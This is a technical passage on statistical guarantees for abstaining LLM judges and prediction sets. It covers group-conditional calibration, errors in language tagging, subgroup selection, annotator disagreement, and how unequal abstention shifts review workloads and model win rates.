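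Earlier work by Vovk and by Lei and Wasserman showed that, without assumptions about the data, a method can guarantee coverage for each exact input only by producing prediction intervals of infinite expected length at almost every input, except those common enough to recur. For example, if no earlier patient had exactly the same features as a new one, the data can't rule out that outcomes are different for patients with those features.

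One compromise is to require coverage in every subgroup that makes up at least a share s of the population. As in the Bengali example, a user could try to do this by tightening the average guarantee, to an overall error rate of α × s. With α = 5% and s = 10%, that means 99.5% intervals, which are usually much wider than 95% intervals. Barber and colleagues prove that essentially no method can do better than this crude approach.

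The difficulty comes from asking for every possible subgroup. For a smaller collection, the difficulty depends on its VC dimension, the largest number of points from which the collection can pick out every possible subset. A list of 20 groups has a VC dimension of at most 4, because picking out every subset of five points takes 32 groups. Neighbourhoods of similar questions form a far richer collection. If a language model represents each question as a point in a space with 1,024 dimensions, and a neighbourhood is a ball in that space, the VC dimension is 1,025. Barber and colleagues show that for balls, the crude approach is again the best available once the VC dimension reaches 2n + 2, where n is the number of labelled cases. With 500 labels, that threshold is 1,002, which is below 1,025, so a useful guarantee for every neighbourhood is out of reach.

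### The same limit for an abstaining judge

These theorems are about prediction sets, but a simple argument gives a similar limit for judges. Suppose the calibration set contains no Bengali cases, and consider two situations that differ only in whether people agree with all of the judge's Bengali verdicts or none of them. The calibration data look the same in both, so the procedure is equally likely to allow Bengali verdicts. If people agree with none, any Bengali verdict breaks the guarantee, which may happen in at most a fraction δ of calibrations. The judge must therefore abstain on Bengali in at least a fraction 1 − δ of calibrations, even if people would have agreed with all its Bengali verdicts.

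Most new questions don't appear in the calibration set, so a guarantee for each question would make the judge abstain on almost every question. A judge's agreement rate on a single question is a conditional mean, and *Conditional predictive inference with Lᵏ-coverage control* (2025) lists several proofs that inference on conditional means has similar limits.

A handful of cases isn't enough either. With α = δ = 0.1, a judge that is wrong slightly more than 10% of the time at every level of confidence still gets 21 cases in a row right in about 11% of samples. Any method that always gives verdicts after such a sample breaks the guarantee too often, so the minimum of 22 isn't specific to the binomial test. *Group-Conditional Conformal Risk Control* proves a similar minimum for prediction sets, for guarantees that hold only on average over calibration sets. With a 10% limit and fewer than nine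 cases in a group, a deterministic method must return the largest possible set even if there are no errors in those cases.

The proof allows exceptions for methods that borrow data from other groups or use other information, but borrowing requires assumptions. *Certify or Refuse* (2026), for example, certifies the error rate among accepted cases after the mix of cases changes. It assumes that the error rate for a given input stays the same and that the calibration data cover every kind of case in the new mix. The second assumption fails for a language missing from the calibration data.

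Protecting groups that nobody has specified is as hard for judges as for prediction intervals. With one label per question, the user can't tell whether errors are spread evenly or concentrated in some unknown set of questions that the judge always gets wrong. The user would again have to tighten the overall target, and for small groups, individual annotators' labels are too noisy to certify the tighter target.

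### Thresholds fitted to overlapping groups

Between one average and a guarantee for every input are methods that let the threshold depend on all the groups a case belongs to. Jung, Noarov and colleagues (2022), in *Batch Multivalid Conformal Prediction*, proposed two of them for prediction sets. Each possible answer gets a score for how poorly it fits the model's prediction, and the set contains all answers with scores up to a threshold. In their simpler method, BatchGCP, the threshold for a case is

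f(x) = f₀(x) + the sum of λ_g over all groups g that contain x,

where f₀ is a starting threshold and λ_g is an adjustment for group g. A long medical question in Bengali gets three adjustments.

BatchGCP finds the adjustments by quantile regression, which minimises a penalty called the pinball loss. The penalty is the distance between the correct answer's score and the threshold, multiplied by 1 − α if the score is above the threshold and by α if it is below. A small increase in λ_g raises the penalty for the group's cases below the threshold and lowers it for those above. At the minimum, these two effects cancel within every group. For α = 0.1 and a group of 100 cases, this happens with 90 cases below and 10 above, since 0.1 × 90 = 0.9 × 10. The sets then contain the correct answer for 90% of each group, even when groups overlap.

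The second method, BatchMVP, is also designed to give the right coverage at each value of the threshold within each group. It works like the multicalibration algorithm, but corrects quantiles instead of averages.

In *Conformal Prediction with Conditional Guarantees*, Gibbs, Cherian and Candès (2023) include the new case in the regression. Its score is unknown, so in principle the method repeats the fit for every possible score and keeps the answers whose scores fall within the resulting threshold. A faster algorithm avoids most of this work.

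| Method | Coverage within each named group | How the guarantee holds |
|---|---|---|
| BatchGCP | Close to 1 − α | With high probability over calibration sets |
| BatchMVP | Close to 1 − α, also at each common threshold value | With high probability over calibration sets |
| Gibbs and colleagues | At least 1 − α | On average over calibration sets |

The first two methods assume that scores vary smoothly, which a user can ensure by adding a little random noise. In a simulation with 20 overlapping groups and 15,000 calibration cases, BatchGCP's coverage was almost exactly on target in every group, and BatchMVP's was off by at most about one percentage point. Using the strictest threshold among each case's groups gave coverage well above the target in nearly all groups.

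Gibbs and colleagues found that BatchGCP fell noticeably short when there was one group for every 10 to 20 calibration cases, while their own method stayed near the target. With continuous scores, their coverage exceeds the target by at most

number of groups / ((n + 1) × the group's share of cases).

With 18 groups and 20,000 calibration cases, this is 1.8 percentage points for a group that makes up 5% of cases. With 2,000 calibration cases it is 18 points, which is too large to be informative for a 90% target. *Non-exchangeable Conformal Prediction with Optimal Transport* (2025) reports that the method's sets were much larger than optimal in practice.

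No one seems to have extended these fitted thresholds to disagreement among accepted verdicts in published work. Coverage never falls as prediction sets grow, but a judge's disagreement rate can rise when the threshold becomes stricter, and the number of verdicts it averages over also changes. *A Joint Finite-Sample Certificate for Adaptive Selective Conformal Risk Control* (2026) treats the possible rise and the changing number of verdicts as separate obstacles.

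Several papers solve part of the problem. Angelopoulos gives one guarantee for accepted cases under a single threshold and another for overlapping groups, but the second is for removing average bias from predictions of reoffending, not for abstention. *Group-Conditional Conformal Risk Control* handles overlapping groups only when larger sets never increase the error. According to *Neyman-Pearson Classification with Indecisions* (2026), some methods limit errors among selected predictions for protected groups, but they control the expected proportion of errors and have no failure probability δ.

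A user can still combine fitted adjustments with the binomial test.

1. Use part of the labels to fit an adjustment for each group, then freeze the adjustments.
2. Accept a case if its confidence is at least t plus the adjustments for its groups.
3. On the remaining labels, lower t through a list fixed in advance, and continue only while every group's upper bound on disagreement is at most α.

For each value of t, the acceptance rule is fixed before the test, so the binomial bound is valid in every group. As with a single common threshold, the bound needs no correction for the number of groups. Poor adjustments reduce the number of verdicts but don't invalidate the guarantee. *Group-Conditional Conformal Risk Control* proves the corresponding result for its prediction sets.

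### Which groups a user can define

As in Mondrian calibration, the user must fix the groups before examining the calibration labels and be able to assign a new case to its group without a human label. The system must record group membership in the same way during calibration and use. *Available Guardrails* (Priye, Wang and colleagues, 2026) lists four things to fix before drawing the certification sample: the confidence score, the assignment of cases to groups, the order of the thresholds and the distribution of cases. *A CallM Judge Is a Better Judge* also defines its groups independently of the judge's score, so that recalibrating the judge doesn't move cases between groups.

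These rules exclude a difficulty tier based on annotator disagreement. However, a developer could train a model on separate data to predict disagreement from the question and answers, then use the prediction as the group. The guarantee would then cover cases predicted to be contested. If the model misses many contested cases, they end up in the other tier, and agreement on them could be much lower than that tier's average.

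A tier based on the judge's own confidence is statistically valid if the boundaries are fixed in advance, since confidence doesn't depend on the human label. But such a tier doesn't measure difficulty. A hard question that the judge gets wrong with 99% confidence counts as easy, and changing the judge or its prompt can move the question to another tier. This is why Salem and colleagues also tested tiers based on another model's score. Difficulty ratings from people who see only the question would also avoid this problem, if the user can get them for every new case.

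Mixed-language cases need an explicit grouping rule. A Hindi question might have one answer in Hindi and another partly in English. The user can group the case by the language of the question, put it in a separate mixed group, or count it in both languages. A separate group gives the clearest guarantee but may have too few labels to allow any verdicts. Assigning mixed cases to Hindi avoids that, but the Hindi guarantee then weakens if mixed text becomes more common and the judge handles it worse. Counting a case in both languages requires a method that supports overlapping groups.

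### What a 5% tagging error does

If software detects the language, the guarantee applies to cases tagged as Bengali, which aren't exactly the cases written in Bengali. It remains valid for the tagged cases as long as the software makes the same kinds of error during calibration and use. *SpeedCP* (2025) describes a similar situation for prediction sets, where the coverage guarantee holds for estimated features, but errors in the estimates weaken it for the true features.

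Suppose first that 5% of the accepted verdicts on Bengali text carry an English tag, and that no other language is tagged as Bengali. If disagreement is 10% on the correctly tagged cases and 40% on the others, the rate for all Bengali text is

0.95 × 10% + 0.05 × 40% = 11.5%.

Even if every mistagged verdict were wrong, the rate would be only 14.5%.

Errors in the other direction can matter more when the group is small. The earlier example had 1,400 English cases and 200 Bengali ones. If 5% of each language's cases get the other's tag, the group tagged as Bengali contains 190 Bengali cases and 70 English ones, so more than a quarter of it is English. The counts below assume that the judge accepts 80% of the mistagged cases in both directions and 40% of the correctly tagged Bengali ones.

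| Text and tag | Accepted verdicts | Disagreements |
|---|---|---|
| English, tagged Bengali | 56 | 1 |
| Bengali, tagged Bengali | 76 | 12 |
| Bengali, tagged English | 8 | 3 |

The group tagged as Bengali includes easy English cases that lower its disagreement rate. It has 13 disagreements in 132 verdicts, or 9.8%, which meets the 10% limit. Text actually written in Bengali has 15 in 84, or 17.9%, so the threshold is less safe for Bengali than the group's rate suggests.

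Annotators can record the true language while they label. The user can then set thresholds by tag and test them by true language. The thresholds have to depend on the tag because only the tag will be available for a new case. A test for Bengali must include mistagged Bengali cases in their natural proportion, so the user can't sample only from cases tagged as Bengali.

### Finding groups in the data

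Users can't always name in advance the groups where a judge fails. They can look for these groups by training a small decision tree on accepted cases to predict disagreement from features such as topic, length and format. Branches with many disagreements are candidate groups. BatchMVP searches in a similar way, but only within a list of groups that the user supplies.

Labels used to pick out a group can't also be used to certify it in the usual way. Suppose a judge's true disagreement rate is just over 10% in each of 50 groups, and each group has 40 accepted cases. About 54% of the time, at least one group will show nine or more disagreements, an observed rate above 22%, although it is no worse than the others. A group can also look better than it is, which is more dangerous for a guarantee. At α = δ = 0.1, a group passes the test if it has at most one disagreement in 40 cases. Each group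 has about an 8% chance of passing, and at least one of the 50 passes about 98% of the time. A developer who looks for a group where the judge does well and then certifies it on the same labels will therefore almost always find one, even if no group meets the target.

Fresh labels solve this because they played no part in the choice. Once the developer has fixed the group's definition, the newly labelled cases form an ordinary random sample from it, and the number of groups searched no longer matters. The developer has to correct only for the groups in the final test. If the search covers a fixed list of 50 groups, the developer can also validly reuse the labels by testing each group at δ/50, but the minimum number of accepted cases then rises from 22 to 59. A decision tree can produce far too many possible groups for this correction. *Data-driven controlled subgroup selection in clinical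 trials* (2025) can select a subgroup and control the error on the same data, but only under modelling assumptions, such as a linear effect or one that always rises with a patient characteristic.

Data can also suggest which groups to merge when they are too small. In an experiment without an AI judge, *Cross-Domain Uncertainty Quantification for Selective Prediction* (2026) tried to certify a 10% error limit separately for eight kinds of request to an AI assistant. Only calendar queries passed. They had 167 calibration cases, while the other seven kinds had between 32 and 78 each.

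Priye and colleagues developed a method for choosing such merges so that certified groups cover as much traffic as possible. In simulations, a planner given the true error rates covered 15.7 percentage points more traffic than simply balancing the sizes of the merged groups. A planner that used the same labels to estimate the rates and choose the merges gained only 0.5 points, partly because it selected groupings that looked good by chance. Using separate labels to propose and to choose the groupings raised the gain to 6.0 points. A simpler method, merging groups in random order to balance their sizes, came within 2.1 points of that result on average. In every version, the final certificates used another independent sample.

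### When people disagree within a group

A judge can't reach a 90% target in some groups, however many labels the user collects. Suppose annotators choose the majority's answer only 80% of the time on questions about local culture. A judge that always gave the majority's answer would agree with a randomly chosen annotator 80% of the time. No judge could do better without abstaining, since any other answer would match fewer annotators. If the judge gives the majority's answer in only 95% of cases and every case is split 80 to 20, agreement is 0.95 × 80% + 0.05 × 20% = 77%.

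How much abstention can help depends on how the disagreement is distributed. The table assumes a judge that always correctly predicts the majority's answer and how divided people are.

| Pattern of opinion, averaging 80% | Best agreement with abstention | Highest acceptance rate at a 90% target |
|---|---|---|
| Every case split 80 to 20 | 80% | 0% |
| Half unanimous, half split 60 to 40 | 100% | 67% |
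| 60% unanimous, 40% evenly split | 100% | 75% |

In the first pattern, abstaining doesn't help because every case is equally contested. The last pattern is the most favourable possible. If m is the average share of annotators who choose the majority's answer and t is the target, the judge can accept at most (m − 0.5) / (t − 0.5) of the cases, which here is 0.3 / 0.4, or 75%. Real data fall between these patterns. In *Trust or Escalate*, people were less divided on the pairs the judge accepted, but still not unanimous.

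*What Does It Take to Build a Performant Selective Classifier?* (2025) separates these causes in a general bound. A model's shortfall from ideal accuracy on accepted cases is at most the sum of the label noise in those cases, the model's errors in estimating the labels, and the loss from accepting the wrong cases. A better judge reduces the second term, and a better confidence score reduces the third. In a group where the labels for every case are split 80 to 20, the label noise stays at 20% whichever judge is used.

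The user can make the guarantee cover agreement with the majority of a panel instead of with any one person. If three annotators label each case in that group, their majority matches the wider majority 89.6% of the time, so even a perfect judge would miss a 90% target. With five annotators the figure is 94.2%, which makes the target possible at five times the labelling cost. A cheaper option is to set a lower target for the group in advance, such as 75%, and state it openly.

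Before setting a target, the user should check how the 80% was measured. With only a few annotators per case, each person's vote helps decide the majority, which inflates the figure. Three people who choose at random between two answers match their own majority 75% of the time. If all cases are equally contested and the 80% comes from panels of three, only about 72% of all annotators would choose the more popular answer, so a judge could agree with a single annotator at most about 72% of the time.

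## How group guarantees change who gets an automated verdict

When every group must meet the same agreement target, the judge abstains more in the groups where its verdicts are less reliable. People then have to review more of those groups' cases, or the groups will be underrepresented in the evaluation.

### The review workload

Suppose a judge has a separate threshold for each subject and meets a 90% agreement target in every subject where it gives verdicts. In this invented example, it gives verdicts on 80% of everyday questions and 50% of medical ones. No threshold meets the target for law, so the judge abstains on every legal case.

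| Subject | Cases | Automated verdicts | Human reviews | Share of cases | Share of reviews |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Everyday | 1,400 | 1,120 | 280 | 70% | 41% |
| Medicine | 400 | 200 | 200 | 20% | 29% |
| Law | 200 | 0 | 200 | 10% | 29% |
| All | 2,000 | 1,320 | 680 | 100% | 100% |

A legal case is five times as likely as an everyday one to need a reviewer, and that reviewer should be a lawyer. Overall acceptance can also fall. Under Salem and colleagues' hierarchical method, it fell by 22–37 percentage points for two of the models.

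Yao, Zhou and colleagues (2026) compared acceptance rates across 51 languages in *One Confidence Threshold, Unequal Coverage*. They tested classifiers from OpenAI, Microsoft and Perplexity, not judges, on 1,000 requests to a digital assistant in each language. For each request, the classifiers chose what the user wanted from 59 options. The researchers used half of the requests to fit a threshold for each language so that at most 5% of accepted answers were wrong. The table shows acceptance on the other half, averaged over 200 random splits.

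| Classifier | English | Average of the other 50 languages | Lowest language |
|---|---|---|---|
| gpt-6-luna (OpenAI) | 57.8% | 40.5% | 9.8% (Javanese) |
| Microsoft-Decision-1 | 81.1% | 63.1% | 29.4% (Burmese) |
| Perplexity Decider | 86.7% | 67.8% | 39.6% (Khmer) |

These thresholds relied on the observed error rate, so about half of them led to error rates above the 5% limit on new requests. The average error was still close to 5%.

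Lower accuracy outside English explains only part of the gap. Yao and colleagues applied a common threshold of 0.9 to requests that a classifier answered correctly in both English and another language. The English version passed more often, by 8.6–11.7 points on average. The requests were originally in English, which might have favoured the English versions, but the gap was larger (25.0–33.4 points) for requests that native speakers wrote in 16 African languages and people then translated into English.

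### Equal agreement, equal acceptance and the worst group

A user might want equal agreement across groups, equal acceptance rates, or the best possible result for the worst group. The first two goals conflict when the judge's confidence separates right verdicts from wrong ones better in one group than in another. In this invented example, the judge is right on 80 of 100 cases in each language.

| | Language A | Language B |
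|---|---|---|
| Right in the more confident half | 48 of 50 (96%) | 42 of 50 (84%) |
| Right in the less confident half | 32 of 50 (64%) | 38 of 50 (76%) |

If the judge accepts the more confident half of its verdicts in each language, agreement is 96% in language A and 84% in language B. With a 90% target, it can accept that half in A but nothing in B. It could meet the target in both languages with equal acceptance rates only by abstaining on everything.

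Confidence scores can be perfectly calibrated in both languages here, at 0.96 and 0.64 in A and 0.84 and 0.76 in B. In *Does System One Transfer?*, Fadli, Rusdah and colleagues (2026) found a similar pattern in Jev, a commercial classifier. Its calibration error was no larger in Indonesian regional languages than in Indonesian, but its confidence scores were worse at separating errors from correct answers.

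A user who wants the best result for the worst group has no reason to withhold automated verdicts in language A. At a 90% agreement target, the judge issues no verdicts in language B either way, and automating half of A's cases frees reviewers to work on B. If the user instead requires verdicts for half of the cases in each language, agreement in the worse language can be at most 84%.

Researchers disagree about whether unequal abstention is unfair. In *Knowing When to Defer* (2025), models that predict pupils' answers to mathematics questions abstained on 15–18% of cases for younger pupils and 22–29% for older ones. The paper attributes the difference to harder questions and doesn't consider it unfair. *Unequal Uncertainty* (2025) warns that abstention can amplify existing disparities when uncertainty is concentrated in under-represented groups. For an abstaining judge, fairness depends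 largely on whether the cases it passes on are reviewed as promptly and accurately as the ones it decides.

Equal guarantees can also produce unequal benefits. In *Conformal Prediction Sets Can Cause Disparate Impact*, Cresswell, Kumar and colleagues (2024) ran randomised trials in which people used prediction sets to help with difficult classification tasks. Calibrating each group separately equalises coverage, but it tends to enlarge the sets for hard groups and shrink them for easy ones. Smaller sets help people more, so accuracy gains differed more between groups than with a single calibration for all groups.

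Cresswell and colleagues recommend equal set sizes instead. The closest equivalent for a judge is equal acceptance, but the comparison is imperfect because a person always made the final decision in the trials. If a user lowers a judge's threshold to equalise acceptance, the extra verdicts take effect without a person checking them.

### Setting the acceptance rate for each group

Schreuder and Chzhen (2021), in *Classification with abstention but without disparities*, let the user choose each group's acceptance rate. Their method minimises the error rate among accepted predictions under two conditions for every group g:

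P(model gives a prediction | group g) = c_g

P(prediction is positive | model gives a prediction, group g) = the same value for all groups.

Here c_g is the chosen acceptance rate. The condition on positive predictions is called demographic parity. For example, it would require a model to predict a high income for equal shares of women and men. The best classifier under these conditions abstains on a band of scores that differs in position and width by group. The method finds these bands by adjusting the scores of an existing classifier.

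This adjustment needs no labels, because a model's acceptance rate depends only on its scores. With K groups and n unlabelled cases in a group, the actual acceptance rate differs from c_g by at most

√(ln(8K/δ) / n) + 2/n,

in all groups at once, with probability at least 1 − δ. For three groups, δ = 0.1 and 10,000 cases per group, the difference is at most 2.4 percentage points.

Schreuder and Chzhen tested the method on US census data and German credit data, requiring it to decide the same share of cases for women and men, from 80% to 99%. On the census data, demographic parity lowered accuracy, but moderate abstention restored it to the original classifier's level or higher. On the German data, abstaining on 1% of cases was enough to restore accuracy, though results varied more because the dataset had only 1,000 people.

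The method doesn't guarantee agreement within each group. With acceptance set at 50% in both languages, agreement would still be 96% in language A and 84% in language B. Demographic parity is also a poor fit for comparing chatbots. If "positive" means that a particular chatbot wins, parity would force that chatbot to win equally often in every language, which would hide real differences in quality.

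*Interpretable and Fair Mechanisms for Abstaining Classifiers* (2025) describes a newer method that abstains when a prediction is likely to be unfair as well as when it is uncertain. On census data, when the model abstained only because of uncertainty, the share of high earners it missed differed by 40 percentage points between white men and Black women. With the new method, the largest gap between groups was 20 points.

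### Making abstention help every group

Jones and colleagues showed that raising a threshold can lower accuracy in the weakest group. Bu, Lee and colleagues (2021), in *Fair Selective Classification via Sufficiency*, prevent this with a condition called sufficiency:

P(label | features, group) = P(label | features).

Sufficiency means that once the features a model extracts from a case are known, also knowing the case's group doesn't help predict the label. The model's scores can then be calibrated in every group. When they are, as with multicalibration, each group's accuracy on accepted cases equals its average confidence on those cases. Raising the threshold removes the least confident cases, so neither can fall.

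Sufficiency doesn't make the groups equal. In the two-language example, accepting only the more confident half raises agreement from 80% to 96% in language A and from 80% to 84% in language B.

Bu and colleagues approximate sufficiency by training a separate classifier for each group on shared features. For each case, they compare how well its own group's classifier and a randomly chosen group's classifier predict the label, and they adjust the features to reduce the difference. The results below are averages over all acceptance rates. Precision is the share of positive predictions that are correct, and the gap is the difference in precision between two groups.

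| Dataset | Accuracy, standard training | Accuracy, sufficiency | Precision gap, standard training | Precision gap, sufficiency |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Census incomes | 0.931 | 0.887 | 0.220 | 0.021 |
| Celebrity photographs | 0.852 | 0.975 | 0.094 | 0.013 |
| Online comments | 0.888 | 0.943 | 0.026 | 0.010 |
| Chest X-rays | 0.929 | 0.934 | 0.064 | 0.031 |

The gap shrank on all four datasets, but accuracy fell on the census data, which the researchers had made unusually hard by removing all but 50 of the high earners of one sex. The results also call for caution because Peters, Crosbie and colleagues (2022) tried to reproduce them in *[¬Re] Reproducing 'Fair Selective Classification via Sufficiency'*, which the journal labelled "¬Re" to mark an unsuccessful replication.

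*Selective Regression Under Fairness Criteria* (2021) extends the theorem to numerical predictions, such as a judge's scores. When sufficiency holds, squared error falls in every group as the model abstains more.

### Win rates and model rankings

Unequal acceptance can change which model appears better. Suppose the judge in the three-subject example compares model X with model Y. For simplicity, assume that all its verdicts are right and the accepted cases in each subject are typical of that subject.

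| Subject | Share of cases | Share of verdicts | Model X's win rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Everyday | 70% | 85% | 55% |
| Medicine | 20% | 15% | 35% |
| Law | 10% | 0% | 20%, unknown to the judge |

Model X wins 47.5% of all 2,000 cases, but it appears to be ahead in the automated verdicts, where it wins 686 of 1,320, or 52.0%. Everyday questions, where X is strong, make up a larger share of the automated verdicts than of the full set.

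The usual correction weights each subject's win rate by its share of all cases:

overall win rate = Σ p_g × (win rate in g),

where p_g is the share of cases in group g. This is equivalent to multiplying each verdict by its subject's share of cases divided by its share of verdicts. For law, that means dividing by zero. Leaving law out gives 50.6%, which describes a mix of tasks without any law. Model X's win rate in law could be anything from 0% to 100%, so its overall win rate could be anywhere from 45.5% to 55.5%, and the automated verdicts can't show which model is better.

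A random sample of human reviews supplies the missing data. If lawyers review 50 legal cases and prefer model X in 10, the overall estimate is 47.5%. Law is a tenth of the cases, so this small sample adds a standard error of just 0.6 percentage points.

*When Can You Trust Your Synthetic Users?* (2026) includes a safeguard for a similar problem in consumer surveys simulated by language models. Its method reweights to account for missing human responses, but withholds the estimate if some kinds of people had too little chance of responding. It withheld 99 estimates in one set of 12,000 attempts. A leaderboard could likewise withhold an overall score when a subject has too few verdicts.

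Reweighting by subject doesn't correct for selection within a subject. Judges tend to accept cases where people disagree less, so a model that wins many close comparisons could look worse than it is. The user can fix this by treating the abstained cases in each subject as a separate group and estimating their win rate from human reviews.

Wrong verdicts can also bias the result. At 90% agreement, a win rate can be off by up to 10 points if all the errors favour the same model. Lee and colleagues tested their correction for judge errors on Chatbot Arena and found that uncorrected verdicts could change the ranking of models.

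Reports of win rates should therefore include acceptance rates. *MM-JudgeBias* (2026), a benchmark for judges of images and text, does this in a test where judges may answer "N/A" to deliberately altered cases. It excludes the "N/A" answers from the scores and reports their share separately. For two kinds of alteration, some judges abstained on more than half of the cases.

### Remedies for a group without verdicts

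The calibration labels usually show why a group failed.

| What the labels show | Problem | Remedy |
|---|---|---|
| Few disagreements, but too few accepted cases to pass the test | Too little evidence | More labels |
| Agreement no higher when confidence is high | Poor ranking | A better confidence measure |
| Many errors that another judge avoids | A weak judge | A stronger judge for this group |
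| Annotators often disagree with each other | Contested cases | A lower target, stated openly |

More labels help certify a group if the judge is good enough. Yao and colleagues used fixed-sequence testing to certify a 5% error limit in each language, with δ = 0.1. Going from 150 to 500 labels per language raised the share of successful certifications from 30% to 87% for Microsoft's classifier, but only from 2% to 18% for OpenAI's. If a group fails and the user tries again with more labels, the user must split δ across the attempts, unless they chose a test that allows repeated checks.

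A better confidence measure has to rank the cases differently, because rescaling the scores can't fix a poor ranking. *What Does It Take to Build a Performant Selective Classifier?* recommends scores that use more information about each case or combine several models.

A stronger judge can reduce errors. In one test by Jung and colleagues, replacing Mixtral-8×7B with GPT-4 in a cascade of three judges raised the acceptance rate from 68.3% to 77.6% at an 80% agreement target. A user could limit the cost by adding the stronger judge only for law, but would need to calibrate it on legal cases.

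Translation may achieve something similar for languages. When Yao and colleagues translated every request into English, English's lead in acceptance at the 5% error target fell from 17–19 points to 7–14. Fadli and colleagues found that human translations into Indonesian raised accuracy by up to 37 points. A judge that reads a translation can check facts but can't assess the grammar or tone of the original.

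A lower target helps most when a group falls just short of the original one. In the earlier Bengali example, the user could guarantee only 57% agreement, barely better than a coin flip, even at the strictest threshold.

Human review can provide a result whatever the reason for the abstention, but only if there are enough qualified reviewers. *Too Much of the Same* (2026) warns that abstention can also affect reviewers' accuracy. When one class is rare, models tend to abstain on a disproportionate share of its cases, and seeing many similar cases in a row can bias people's decisions. Mixing in some randomly chosen cases on which the judge did not abstain would make the review queue more varied and provide fresh labels for checking the thresholds.
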